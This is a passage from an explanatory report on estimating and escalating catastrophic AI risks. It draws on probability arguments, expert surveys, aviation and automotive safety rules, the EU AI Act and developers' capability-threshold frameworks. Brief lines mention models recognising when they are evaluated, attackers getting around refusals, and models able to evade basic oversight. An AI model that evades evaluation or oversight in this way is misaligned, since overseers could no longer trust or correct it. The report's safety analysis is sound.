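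The trials aren't independent either. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI system that detects phishing emails. Attackers who fail 100 times learn from it, so their next attempt is more likely to work. An analyst who treated every attempt as the same would underestimate the chance that one eventually gets through. Defenders learn too, so the estimate could be too low or too high, and the rule of three can't be used to tell which. The record may also omit problems, since Jackson and colleagues note that nobody documents near misses well.

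### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Suppose that a careful scientific report calculates the probability of some catastrophe as one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a reader should usually believe a higher figure. The report gives the probability only on the assumption that its own argument is sound, and scientists make mistakes far more often than once in a billion arguments. The full probability is

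P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

In the example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The risk from a flawed argument is therefore one in a million. The other term in the sum, which comes from the report's calculation, is only one in a billion, so it adds almost nothing to the total.

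A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in the top journals. They also describe Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test that exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the bomb's designers had left a reaction involving one form of lithium out of their calculations.

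Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before one American collider opened, physicists calculated that it had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth. The calculation had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth and the stars having survived similar collisions in nature, but no one would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't. The corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

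When the calculated probability is one in a billion, a flaw in the calculation could mean that the true probability is much higher, but it could lower the estimate by at most one in a billion. The objection that a flaw could just as easily mean a lower probability would be fair if the calculated probability were 50%.

A second objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of work could ever show that something is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that independent arguments can back each other up. A safety study for the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva first argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. In case they didn't, the study also argued that certain dense stars would not have survived if such black holes were dangerous. The black holes could be a threat only if both arguments failed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that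 a physicist involved in the study put the risk at less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk. Even with two independent arguments, that figure is hard to accept, because no argument is that reliable.

The weakest part of the method is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The result depends on this probability, but Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. If it were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in their example would be about two in a billion, close to the figure originally reported. The formula shows that a tiny calculated probability isn't enough to dismiss a risk, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

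Likewise, nearly all of the averaged probability of the pandemic in the example register comes from the chance that the assessors' best estimate is wrong.

### What experts estimate

Researchers can also ask experts for estimates instead of calculating them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the others' answers and reasons before each new round. 214 experts completed all three rounds.

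The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and the experts rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an equally grave harm to something like democracy.

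The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within the five years if governments and companies took no new measures. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards, they still put five risks above 10% and none below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues caution that these numbers describe what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. When someone's forecasts are calibrated, about 10% of the events they give a 10% chance happen. The panelists were specialists in AI risk with no known record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than most. The estimates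 also depend on how a catastrophe is defined. During testing, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

Saeri and colleagues point out that the catastrophes are probably correlated, so it would also be a mistake to combine the 18 figures as if they were independent. Doing so would give at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes in five years, a probability they never asked about.

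An older exercise produced much lower numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. They were either specialists in the relevant fields or "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers encouraged participants to forecast accurately and to give reasons that would improve other people's forecasts. The two groups' forecasts still differed widely. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* gives their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 as 3% for the specialists and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

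The disagreement was large enough that the Forecasting Research Institute organised a follow-up in 2023 to find out what caused it. The follow-up, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the danger and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

The superforecasters' good record on short-term questions is a reason to listen to them, but it may not carry over to AI. Longterm Wiki reports that they gave only a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. This miss weakens the case for preferring their figures just because they are superforecasters, though it doesn't show that their extinction estimate was too low, since AI could advance quickly without killing anyone.

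Much of the gap between the 2022 and 2025 figures comes from differences in the questions asked. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have set the threshold for a catastrophe as high as 800 million deaths. At that threshold, probability estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

### If catastrophe is not a tail risk

A tail risk is very unlikely by the usual estimate. A 10% chance over five years, or about 2.1% a year, is not very unlikely, so by the survey's figures most of these catastrophes aren't tail risks. At the minimum financial loss of $100 billion, each would have an expected loss of about $2.1 billion a year across all the AI in the world. Even if the developer in the example were responsible for only 1% of that, its share would be about $21 million, twice the expected loss from the fraud campaign.

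The lowest tournament figure leads to the same ranking. A 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths between 2022 and 2030 amounts to an expected toll of about 10,000 deaths a year. At $1 million per death, the expected loss would be $10 billion a year, and 1% of that is $100 million. The experts and the forecasters disagree widely about the probability, but ranking risks by expected loss would put AI catastrophe above fraud on either group's estimate.

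On these numbers, a company that multiplied probability by loss would notice the danger without a special rule for severe harms. The developer's original risk matrix would still underrate the danger, because a 2% chance of a $100 billion loss scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity, giving a product of 10, the same as privacy leaks.

This also affects a common objection to taking unlikely disasters seriously, known as Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count, anyone could demand attention for any story by making the imagined harm large enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection does not apply to AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". The survey's figures fit that description, but it is less clear that 0.01% does.

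### Whether to use the numbers

The most practical argument for estimating these probabilities is that a company has to decide what to do with a model anyway. Releasing it, delaying it and doing nothing all imply some view of the risk, and leaving that view unstated doesn't make it more accurate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned NASA against launching it. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either.

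Numbers also make disagreements more specific. Two people who call a pandemic "unlikely" may have estimates that differ a thousandfold without realising it. If they fill in the same model, they may find that they agree about the number of potential attackers but not about how much the AI would help those attackers. Touzet and colleagues add that a model can show which step of an attack the AI would help with most, and therefore where a safeguard would do the most good. Jackson and colleagues think that listing the steps is useful even before anyone estimates a number.

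One argument against these models is that nobody can check their results. An insurer can compare its flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes in these AI models have never happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Some experts at the workshop doubted that more detailed models would help. Each added step needs another estimate, and if the estimates are poor, the detail only makes the result look more accurate than it is. Touzet and colleagues also warn that people give too much weight to a number because it looks precise. For example, a board that sees "0.0001%" in a report may forget that the figure began as someone's guess.

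Jackson and colleagues point out that it is circular to estimate the danger of AI systems by asking similar systems, especially as they become better at recognising when someone is evaluating them.

Some of these problems can be fixed. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models built on different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Two models might disagree about the yearly damage but agree that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another, and that agreement is enough for many decisions. Modellers could also keep a list of their assumptions and update the model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, instead of waiting for an annual review.

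Every model covers only the scenarios its builders thought of, and this problem is harder to fix. The workshop's participants therefore suggested treating many current results as lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can be enough to show that a hazard needs attention or to compare two safeguards, but it is much less useful for showing that a risk is below some acceptable limit. A developer could reasonably use such a model to choose which safeguard to fund next, but would have weak grounds for using it to tell its board that an engineered pandemic was too unlikely to discuss.

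## Escalating catastrophic hazards whatever their likelihood

A developer can tell its staff to take every potential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, to the board and leave the debate about its probability until then. This rule is called severity-first escalation. Aviation only partly follows it, though supporters often cite aviation as a field where every catastrophic hazard goes to the top, however unlikely. Aviation regulators treat catastrophic hazards more strictly than others, but likelihood still affects who may accept one and what they must do about it. The clearest exception is an aircraft design rule.

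### The catastrophic cells of aviation's risk matrices

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes a *Safety Management Manual* (Doc 9859) to help governments and companies manage safety. The edition that ICAO currently presents, the fourth, dates from 2018. Its example risk matrix has five bands on each axis, and the worst severity band, "catastrophic", covers multiple deaths or a destroyed aircraft. A hazard in that band can fall in any of five cells:

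| Likelihood | Meaning | Rating | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to happen many times | Intolerable | Reduce the risk immediately or stop the activity |
| Occasional | Likely to happen sometimes | Intolerable | The same |
| Remote | Unlikely but possible | Intolerable | The same |
| Improbable | Very unlikely, with no known case | Tolerable | Rely on safeguards, possibly with a management decision to accept the risk |
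| Extremely improbable | Almost inconceivable | Tolerable | The same |

ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2023), a guide from one of the agency's expert panels, is stricter about the last two rows. An organisation shouldn't tolerate such a risk unless senior managers accept it after comparing costs and benefits. If the risk is still in those rows after new safeguards are in place, the managers should also consider whether it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would cost far more than it is worth.

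For a catastrophic hazard, likelihood determines whether an airline has to stop the activity or can continue with a manager's approval. No catastrophic hazard is rated "acceptable", which would mean it required no further safeguards. A hazard one step less severe gets that rating if it is almost inconceivable. The matrix is only an example, and each organisation's top management chooses its own zones.

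The FAA drew a similar line in its 2017 order on risk management. For commercial aviation, the catastrophic cells were:

| Likelihood | Expected occurrences across the whole system | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | More than 10 a year | High |
| Probable | 1 to 10 a year | High |
| Remote | Once every 1 to 3 years | High |
| Extremely remote | Once every 3 to 10 years | High |
| Extremely improbable | Less than once every 10 years | Medium, or high with a single-point or common-cause failure |

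A single-point failure is the failure of something that has no backup. In a common-cause failure, one fault disables several components at once, as when a fire burns through both a cable and its spare. Under the exception in the last row, a crash that analysts expect once a century is a high risk if one broken part can cause it, but a medium risk if two unrelated things have to go wrong first.

The FAA replaced this order in 2023 with one it lists as active. Under the new order, staff must reduce and monitor a high risk, and only the heads of the agency's main divisions may accept it. A medium risk needs monitoring but no new safeguards, and the managers responsible for the issue may accept it. Each office sets its own procedure for low risks. In general, the FAA wants the lowest-ranking managers with the necessary authority to make these decisions, which is close to the opposite of escalation.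 A hazard reaches the division heads because of its high overall rating, which depends on likelihood as well as severity.

Severity gets extra weight in one respect, because staff plot each possible effect of a hazard separately and give the hazard the worst of those ratings. A fault that often causes delays and very rarely causes a crash can therefore be rated high-risk because of the crash alone. Offices may also adjust a rating for single-point and common-cause failures when they think it appropriate.

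Both the ICAO matrix and the FAA's 2017 matrix break Cox's rule that the whole bottom row must be green, since neither has a green cell for catastrophes. As a result, the colours are a poor guide to expected loss, but a catastrophe can't be overlooked just because it is in the lowest likelihood band.

### When aviation lets a catastrophe drop out

Under the FAA's current order, staff can still leave out an effect before plotting it, because they don't have to consider effects with a probability below 1 in 100 billion per flight hour. At 10 million flight hours a year, the figure the order uses for its examples, an effect with that probability would occur once in 10,000 years.

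A second provision makes this cut-off harder to abuse. Analysts who rely largely on expert judgement may not give a likelihood below 1 in 10 billion per flight hour, which is ten times the cut-off. They therefore can't dismiss a catastrophe as inconceivable without calculations or measurements. An AI developer could copy this provision. It then couldn't remove the pandemic from the example register based only on the best estimate of 1 in 10 million, because that estimate is a judgement.

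The agency's air traffic division has its own manual, which the FAA (2026) updated in June. Its staff must rate the severity of an effect before they calculate its likelihood, and explain in writing how the effect could occur and why the rating is right. But they apply a test of likelihood before they rate severity, because they only rate effects that are "credible", which means that someone could reasonably expect them under the given conditions and within 30 years, the typical life of an air traffic control system.

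In the example register, the grid cyberattack has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, or about 3% over 30 years. The pandemic has about a 0.03% chance over 30 years, even with the higher, averaged probability. An analyst applying this test might reasonably decide that neither is credible and remove both before rating their severity.

The manual forbids the most obvious misuse of the test, which is assuming that something can't happen because it hasn't happened yet. A facility may never have met the conditions that would cause the worst outcome. Staff must also consider milder effects, because a mild effect that happens often can be a greater risk than a rare disaster.

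### The rule against single failures

Aviation comes closest to ignoring likelihood in an airliner design rule, section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. The rule covers an aircraft's systems, such as its controls, electronics and hydraulics. Separate rules cover the structure, because parts such as wings can't be duplicated. A manufacturer has to show that each catastrophic failure condition, roughly one that would cause multiple deaths, is extremely improbable and can't result from any single failure, however unlikely. The Federal Aviation Administration added the single-failure requirement to the text of the rule in 2024, but it was already in the agency's guidance and in the European rules.

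Milder failures have looser limits:

| Severity of the failure | Maximum probability per flight hour | Can a single failure be allowed to cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Major | About 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million | Yes |
| Catastrophic | About 1 in 1 billion | No |

The figure of one in a billion comes from the accident record of earlier aircraft. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators thought that a new aircraft should do no worse, which gave them a limit for all its systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them:

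1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The regulators acknowledge in their guidance that the number 100 is arbitrary. If an aircraft had 500 such conditions and each only just met the target, its systems would cause a crash every 2 million flight hours, five times as often as intended.

This half of the rule sets a risk threshold for each level of severity, so it isn't severity-first. As severity rises, each threshold is a hundred times stricter than the last. If each level were also a hundred times as bad as the one before, all three thresholds would allow the same expected loss. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan describe a similar arrangement in US nuclear power, where plant operators must keep the annual chance of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 and the annual chance of a large radiation release below 1 in a million.

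The ban on single failures, by contrast, applies however unlikely the failure is. Even if engineers calculate that a valve has a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing, they can't use a design in which that failure alone would bring down the aircraft.

This ban is worth having as well as the numerical target because flight testing can't practically show that the target is met. By the rule of three, showing that a failure has less than a one-in-a-billion chance per hour would take 3 billion flight hours without the failure. US airlines flew about 18 million hours a year between 2009 and 2018, so the test would take the whole industry about 170 years. Manufacturers have to calculate the probability instead. The calculation could be wrong, and by Ord and colleagues' argument, that error may be the larger risk when the calculated probability is this low.

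Suppose that two sensors each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and that a crash requires both to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a crash is 1 in 10 billion, ten times better than the target of 1 in a billion. But if 1% of the failures come from something that disables both sensors, such as ice, the chance is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times worse than the target. That is still a hundred times lower than the chance with one sensor. The rule that no single failure may cause a crash guarantees at least this much protection, even if the engineers' probabilities are badly wrong. Engineers also have to look for common causes of failure, because the rule doesn't ensure that the backup is independent.

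### How a low severity rating defeated the rule

The stricter requirements apply only if the manufacturer rates a failure as catastrophic. Boeing didn't give that rating to a failure of MCAS, new software on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving its horizontal tail. On each flight, MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could activate it by mistake.

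Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. It assumed pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it with a procedure they already knew. A major failure is acceptable if its probability is below about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, even if a single fault can cause it, so Boeing could rely on one sensor. During development, Boeing also let the software move the tail about four times as far as originally planned.

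In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had omitted the sensor failure itself. The test pilots dealt only with the nose-down movement, but the pilots on the two flights also faced a shaking control column and warnings about their speed and altitude, all caused by the same faulty sensor. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but a 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic.

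Boeing's severity rating was a judgement about likelihood. Everyone knew that an aircraft would crash if its nose kept going down and nobody corrected it, but Boeing rated the failure as less than catastrophic because it thought pilots would almost certainly correct it. If Boeing had rated the worst outcome without relying on the pilots, the ban on catastrophic single failures would have ruled out the design, without any need to estimate how often sensors break.

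This problem could occur under any severity-first rule that lets people count safeguards when rating severity. The FAA's air traffic manual, for example, tells staff to take existing controls into account. An AI developer could make the same mistake by rating the pandemic as a minor incident because its model usually refuses to help with biological weapons. It would be safer to rate the harm as if the safeguards had failed, and to consider the safeguards when deciding whether to accept the risk.

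The FAA's response to the first crash also shows how much likelihood and practicality matter once an aircraft is in service. In late 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. The redesigned MCAS software compares readings from both sensors. While a fix is being developed, the FAA's current order still allows a higher risk than the agency would originally have accepted.

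### Severity in car makers' failure analysis

Car makers gave severity more weight without making it the only consideration. Their engineers list the ways a part could fail and rate each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales: severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to catch in time). They used to multiply the three ratings and deal first with the failures that scored highest. This had the same weaknesses as multiplying scores on a risk matrix.

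In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the product with a table of *action priorities* in a joint handbook. Engineers look up each combination of ratings and find a priority of high, medium or low. The table gives the most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. Two invented failures show the difference:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Action priority |
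|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail without warning | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 | High |
| Air conditioning cools poorly | 5 | 3 | 8 | 120 | Low |

The old method would have put the air conditioning first. If a failure has high priority, the engineers must either improve the safeguards or write down why the existing ones are good enough. The handbook also recommends escalating at least the high- and medium-priority failures with a severity of 9 or 10 to managers for review.

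But likelihood can still override severity. A failure with the maximum severity gets a low priority if its occurrence rating is 1, which engineers should use only when the design has effectively eliminated the failure. This is sensible if the rating is correct, since managers have little reason to review accidents that can't happen, but an incorrect rating gives a lethal failure the lowest priority.

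### Reading the EU AI Act as severity-first

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but doesn't specify how to combine them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) sets out three possible readings of "combination".

- *Expected risk*: use expected loss, under another name.
- *Balancing*: compare the expected risk with the benefits of the system's purpose, then compare the reduction in risk that regulation would bring with what it would cost companies and regulators.
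- *Screening by one factor first*: under a severity-first approach, a regulator sets a minimum severity and spends time estimating probabilities only for systems above it. A probability-first approach does the reverse.

They conclude that the Act combines balancing with a severity-first approach. Using expected risk alone would leave what they call a blind spot, because an extremely severe but very improbable harm could count as minimal risk. Some of the Act's bans don't seem to depend on probability. For instance, the police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with a few exceptions. The Act's list of high-risk uses also starts from serious effects on people, such as those of AI in the courts. A company may argue only afterwards that its particular system poses no significant risk.

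This interpretation is plausible, though the facial recognition example is weaker than it looks. Live facial recognition affects people's privacy every time the police use it, so lawmakers may have banned it because the harm was both severe and nearly certain. A system's purpose can also matter. The Act bans AI that infers employees' emotions but allows it for medical or safety reasons, even though the intrusion is similar. Severity therefore can't be the only test, and Gasiola and colleagues don't say that it is.

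They also point out that the order of screening affects the outcome, because usually only the cases that pass the first screen get a proper assessment. The order wouldn't matter if every system had to pass both a severity test and a probability test. Suppose the developer in the example register first removes everything with a likelihood below 1% and then keeps only expected losses above $2 million. The first step removes the grid cyberattack and the pandemic, and the second removes privacy leaks, leaving only the fraud campaign. If the developer instead starts by removing everything with a severity below $1 billion, the grid attack and the pandemic remain. Both pass the second test, with expected losses of $5 million and, on the averaged probability, $101 million respectively. The two procedures use the same figures and the same second test, but they select no risks in common.

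Gasiola and colleagues worry about *risk hacking*, in which a company chooses whichever method of measurement gives its system a low rating. The Act makes this possible by leaving much of the assessment to companies. For example, a company can measure the probability of harm per conversation. If an AI system harms someone in one of every 10 million conversations, that probability sounds negligible, but a system with a billion conversations a year would harm about 100 people. A company can also collect little data. If it treats probability as the share of past cases in which harm occurred, it can report a probability of zero as long as it has never recorded any harm, which gives it a reason not to look for harm.

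They propose requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which makes it harder for a company to rely on only the most favorable one. A severity-first rule would also make many of these tricks less useful, since a low probability would no longer keep a system from receiving attention. But a company could then try to manipulate the severity rating instead, which may be just as easy for harms that have no agreed unit, such as a loss of privacy or damage to democracy.

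### A severity floor for the example register

Suppose the developer sets a severity floor of $1 billion and makes its board responsible for everything above it.

| Entry | Severity | Above the floor? | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Privacy leaks | $2 million | No | Usual managers |
| B. Fraud campaign | $50 million | No | Usual managers |
| C. Grid cyberattack | $5 billion | Yes | The board |
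| D. Engineered pandemic | $10 trillion | Yes | The board |

Under severity-first escalation, the pandemic goes to the board whether its probability is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 1,000. Its place in the probability-weighted ranking, by contrast, moved from last to first depending on how the assessors handled their uncertainty.

The rule also doesn't require a precise estimate of severity, because staff only have to decide whether the harm could exceed $1 billion. The estimate for the pandemic could be thousands of times too high without affecting the result. But if the estimate for the grid attack were more than five times too high, the attack would fall below the floor, so any argument about the rule is likely to concern entries like C.

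The fraud campaign stays with the usual managers even though it has the largest expected loss on the best estimates. The floor only determines who makes the decision, not how much a hazard matters, so the managers can still spend more on preventing fraud than the board spends on the grid attack.

Real fraud campaigns would vary in cost. Most might cost less than $50 million, while a few might cost billions. Staff therefore need to know whether to rate the typical outcome or the worst credible one. A rule meant to catch catastrophes has to use the worst credible outcome, and the fraud campaign might then go to the board too.

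They also need to know what counts as one hazard. Splitting the grid attack into ten regional entries lowered its rank by expected loss. It would also take the attack below this floor, because each entry would have a severity of only $500 million. The developer could prevent this by adding together harms that could have the same cause. The attacks on all ten grids belong in one entry because one AI model could help attackers with all of them.

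Once an entry reaches the board, its members can order more safeguards, accept the risk, stop the activity or put off the decision. For a model already in use, putting off the decision amounts to accepting the risk for now. At the FAA, managers who know about a hazard and let the operation continue have accepted the risk even if they sign nothing, but a planned change can't go ahead without a signature. An AI developer could use the same distinction for existing models and new releases.

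### Practical objections

Opponents can accept that catastrophes deserve special attention, which is partly a philosophical question, and still doubt that this rule would work.

**Too many hazards would reach the board.** With enough imagination, someone can connect almost any hazard to a disaster. Suppose the developer's staff do this for 120 hazards, and the board has 12 hours a year to discuss them. Each would get six minutes, and the board would probably approve most of them without much thought. The pandemic might get less attention than it would on a short list.

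Raising the floor would also exclude some real catastrophes, so it would be better for the developer to require a written explanation of how each hazard could lead to the harm, and to combine hazards that depend on the same safeguards. If the model's refusals are the main protection against 20 kinds of weapon, the board can discuss how reliable those refusals are instead of discussing each weapon. The board could also delegate the first review to a senior safety committee with the power to stop a release.

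The FAA's air traffic division uses a short process for routine local changes to save time. A small group, which must include people the change could affect, first looks for possible hazards. If nobody finds one, the group records its reasons and a manager signs them. If any member thinks the change could increase the risk, a full panel has to assess it, even if the other members disagree. The short process may not suit the most dangerous AI models, since the FAA itself excludes changes such as new equipment from it.

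A minimum probability would shorten the list further, but it would bring back the estimates the rule was meant to avoid. A company that still wants a minimum should set it very low and, like the FAA, not let anyone place a hazard below it on judgement alone.

**People would argue about severity instead of likelihood.** If a rating of $1 billion means months of delay and a meeting with the board, a product team has an incentive to estimate $900 million. ICAO reports that inspectors find users of ordinary risk matrices "cooking" the definitions or the data to get a green rating, or considering only a harmless consequence and ignoring the ones that could realistically occur. Boeing's rating of MCAS shows how much can depend on one severity judgement, whatever the motive.

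No rule can prevent this entirely, but a company can make it harder. Staff can write down the reasons for each severity rating, as the FAA's air traffic division requires, and compare the rating with published examples, which leave less room for argument. In the FAA's examples, the loss of an instrument that guides aircraft down to the runway counts as minimal if the pilot can abandon the landing and try again. If the same instrument gives a false reading and the aircraft hits the ground, the severity is catastrophic. People who don't depend on the product's release should check the ratings, and if they disagree about whether a hazard is above the floor, it should go to the board.

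Another reason to escalate by severity is that it is often easier to judge than likelihood. Experts' estimates of the chance of an engineered pandemic may differ by a factor of 10,000, but hardly anyone would expect one to cost less than $1 billion. Severity is harder to judge for harms such as mass persuasion or the gradual loss of human control over institutions, because people disagree about how bad the outcome would be or whether it would be bad at all.

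The rule escalates both the grid attack and the pandemic to the board but doesn't rank them, so the board can't use it to decide which to discuss first or how to divide the safety budget. Ranking them by severity alone would put the pandemic first, but it would also mean spending the whole budget on the worst imaginable disaster before spending anything on the next worst.

The board can return to expected loss for this choice, which severity-first escalation was never meant to make. Gasiola and colleagues describe a similar sequence for regulators, who would screen by severity first and then use their limited resources to estimate the probabilities of the hazards that remain. Analysts can make these estimates more carefully when they have two entries to study instead of four, or 20 instead of 400. If the estimates are still too uncertain to rank the two hazards, the board can at least fund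 any safeguard that works against both, such as better protection against theft of the model.

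## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks and in law

A severity-first rule sends the engineered pandemic to the developer's board but doesn't specify when the board should act. Many AI developers have tried to decide that in advance with capability thresholds, which tie safeguards to the results of tests on the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published such policies.

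A developer can follow a rule like this without estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Likelihood still affects the result, because people judge it when they write the threshold and again when they decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

### From a scenario to a decision

Two of these policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI plans to revise its framework, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but the April 2025 version still defines the company's thresholds. Both companies follow roughly the same steps.

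AI companies' safety frameworks begin with scenarios in which a model contributes to a disaster. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, people with only a basic technical background use a model to make a known biological weapon.

The developer then works out which ability the scenario depends on. Google DeepMind identifies the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a given route, and uses that set as its threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for the weapon scenario if it gives novices "meaningful" help compared with what they could do using all the tools available in 2021.

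A company can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so it tests the model for closely related abilities. OpenAI's tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions about fixing problems in the laboratory. The company starts with automated tests and chooses in advance a score that serves as a warning sign. If the results leave doubt, it can order slower studies, such as trials in a real laboratory. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a determined attacker would look for ways around the refusals.

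Tests can miss capabilities, so developers leave a margin for error. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its real thresholds, to catch a model that might otherwise cross a real threshold before the next round of tests.

Once a model crosses the threshold, its developer must apply safeguards. These include measures to prevent misuse, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring its users. They also include measures to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because a thief could remove the protections against misuse.

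Finally, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At Google DeepMind, an internal "governance function" decides. For the most dangerous models, staff must also write a *safety case*, an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

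### The part of the probability that a threshold covers

A catastrophe of this kind needs several things to go wrong, so its probability is a product:

P(harm) = P(the model has the capability) × P(someone attempts the harm, or the model acts on its own) × P(the safeguards fail) × P(the attempt succeeds)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, so the steps don't need to be independent. The two probabilities for the pandemic in the example register could come from figures like these, which are also invented:

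| Step | If the true probability is 1 in 10 million | If it is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the capability | 1% | 50% |
| Someone attempts the harm during the year | 1% | 20% |
| The safeguards fail | 10% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |

A capability threshold concerns only whether the model has the capability. The assessors put 99% of their belief on the lower set of figures and 1% on the higher set, so they think there is about a 1.5% chance that the model has it. The harm can't happen in this way without the capability, so if a test shows that the model has it, the probability of the harm becomes the old average of about 1 in 100,000 divided by 1.5%, or about 1 in 1,500. The expected loss rises from $101 million to $6.8 billion.

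This is a strong argument for acting on the test, but the threshold doesn't determine how good the new safeguards have to be. The safeguards would have to fail about 0.15% of the time, instead of 10%, to bring the expected loss back down to $101 million. Someone else might want a much lower expected loss, or accept a higher one.

Developers judge the other steps before or after the test. Google DeepMind, for example, judges in advance whether attacks would succeed. It recommends only moderately strict security for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, partly because it expects automated defences and society to adapt if someone steals such a model. OpenAI may argue after the test that the people with access to a model won't misuse it, which lowers the chance of an attempt, or that its monitoring would catch them in time, which lowers the chance that the safeguards fail.

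If the model itself might cause the harm, the assessment depends on how inclined it is to do so. Google DeepMind may accept a model that can evade basic oversight if it is "very unlikely" to have the inclinations that would make this dangerous. The decision therefore rests on probability, although no one has to give a numerical estimate.

### When a developer has to rule a capability out

Tests often leave a developer unsure whether a model has a dangerous capability. Suppose its staff think there is a 30% chance that a model could guide a novice through making a weapon. If the rule covers only models that have clearly shown this ability, the developer can release the model without new safeguards. A rule that applies unless the developer can show that the model lacks the ability would require those safeguards, and would shift the burden of proof from the people who are worried to the people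 who want to release the model.

OpenAI has applied the stricter standard at least some of the time. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy that it wrote to comply with AI laws, records that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company did this with its Astra model in August 2026.

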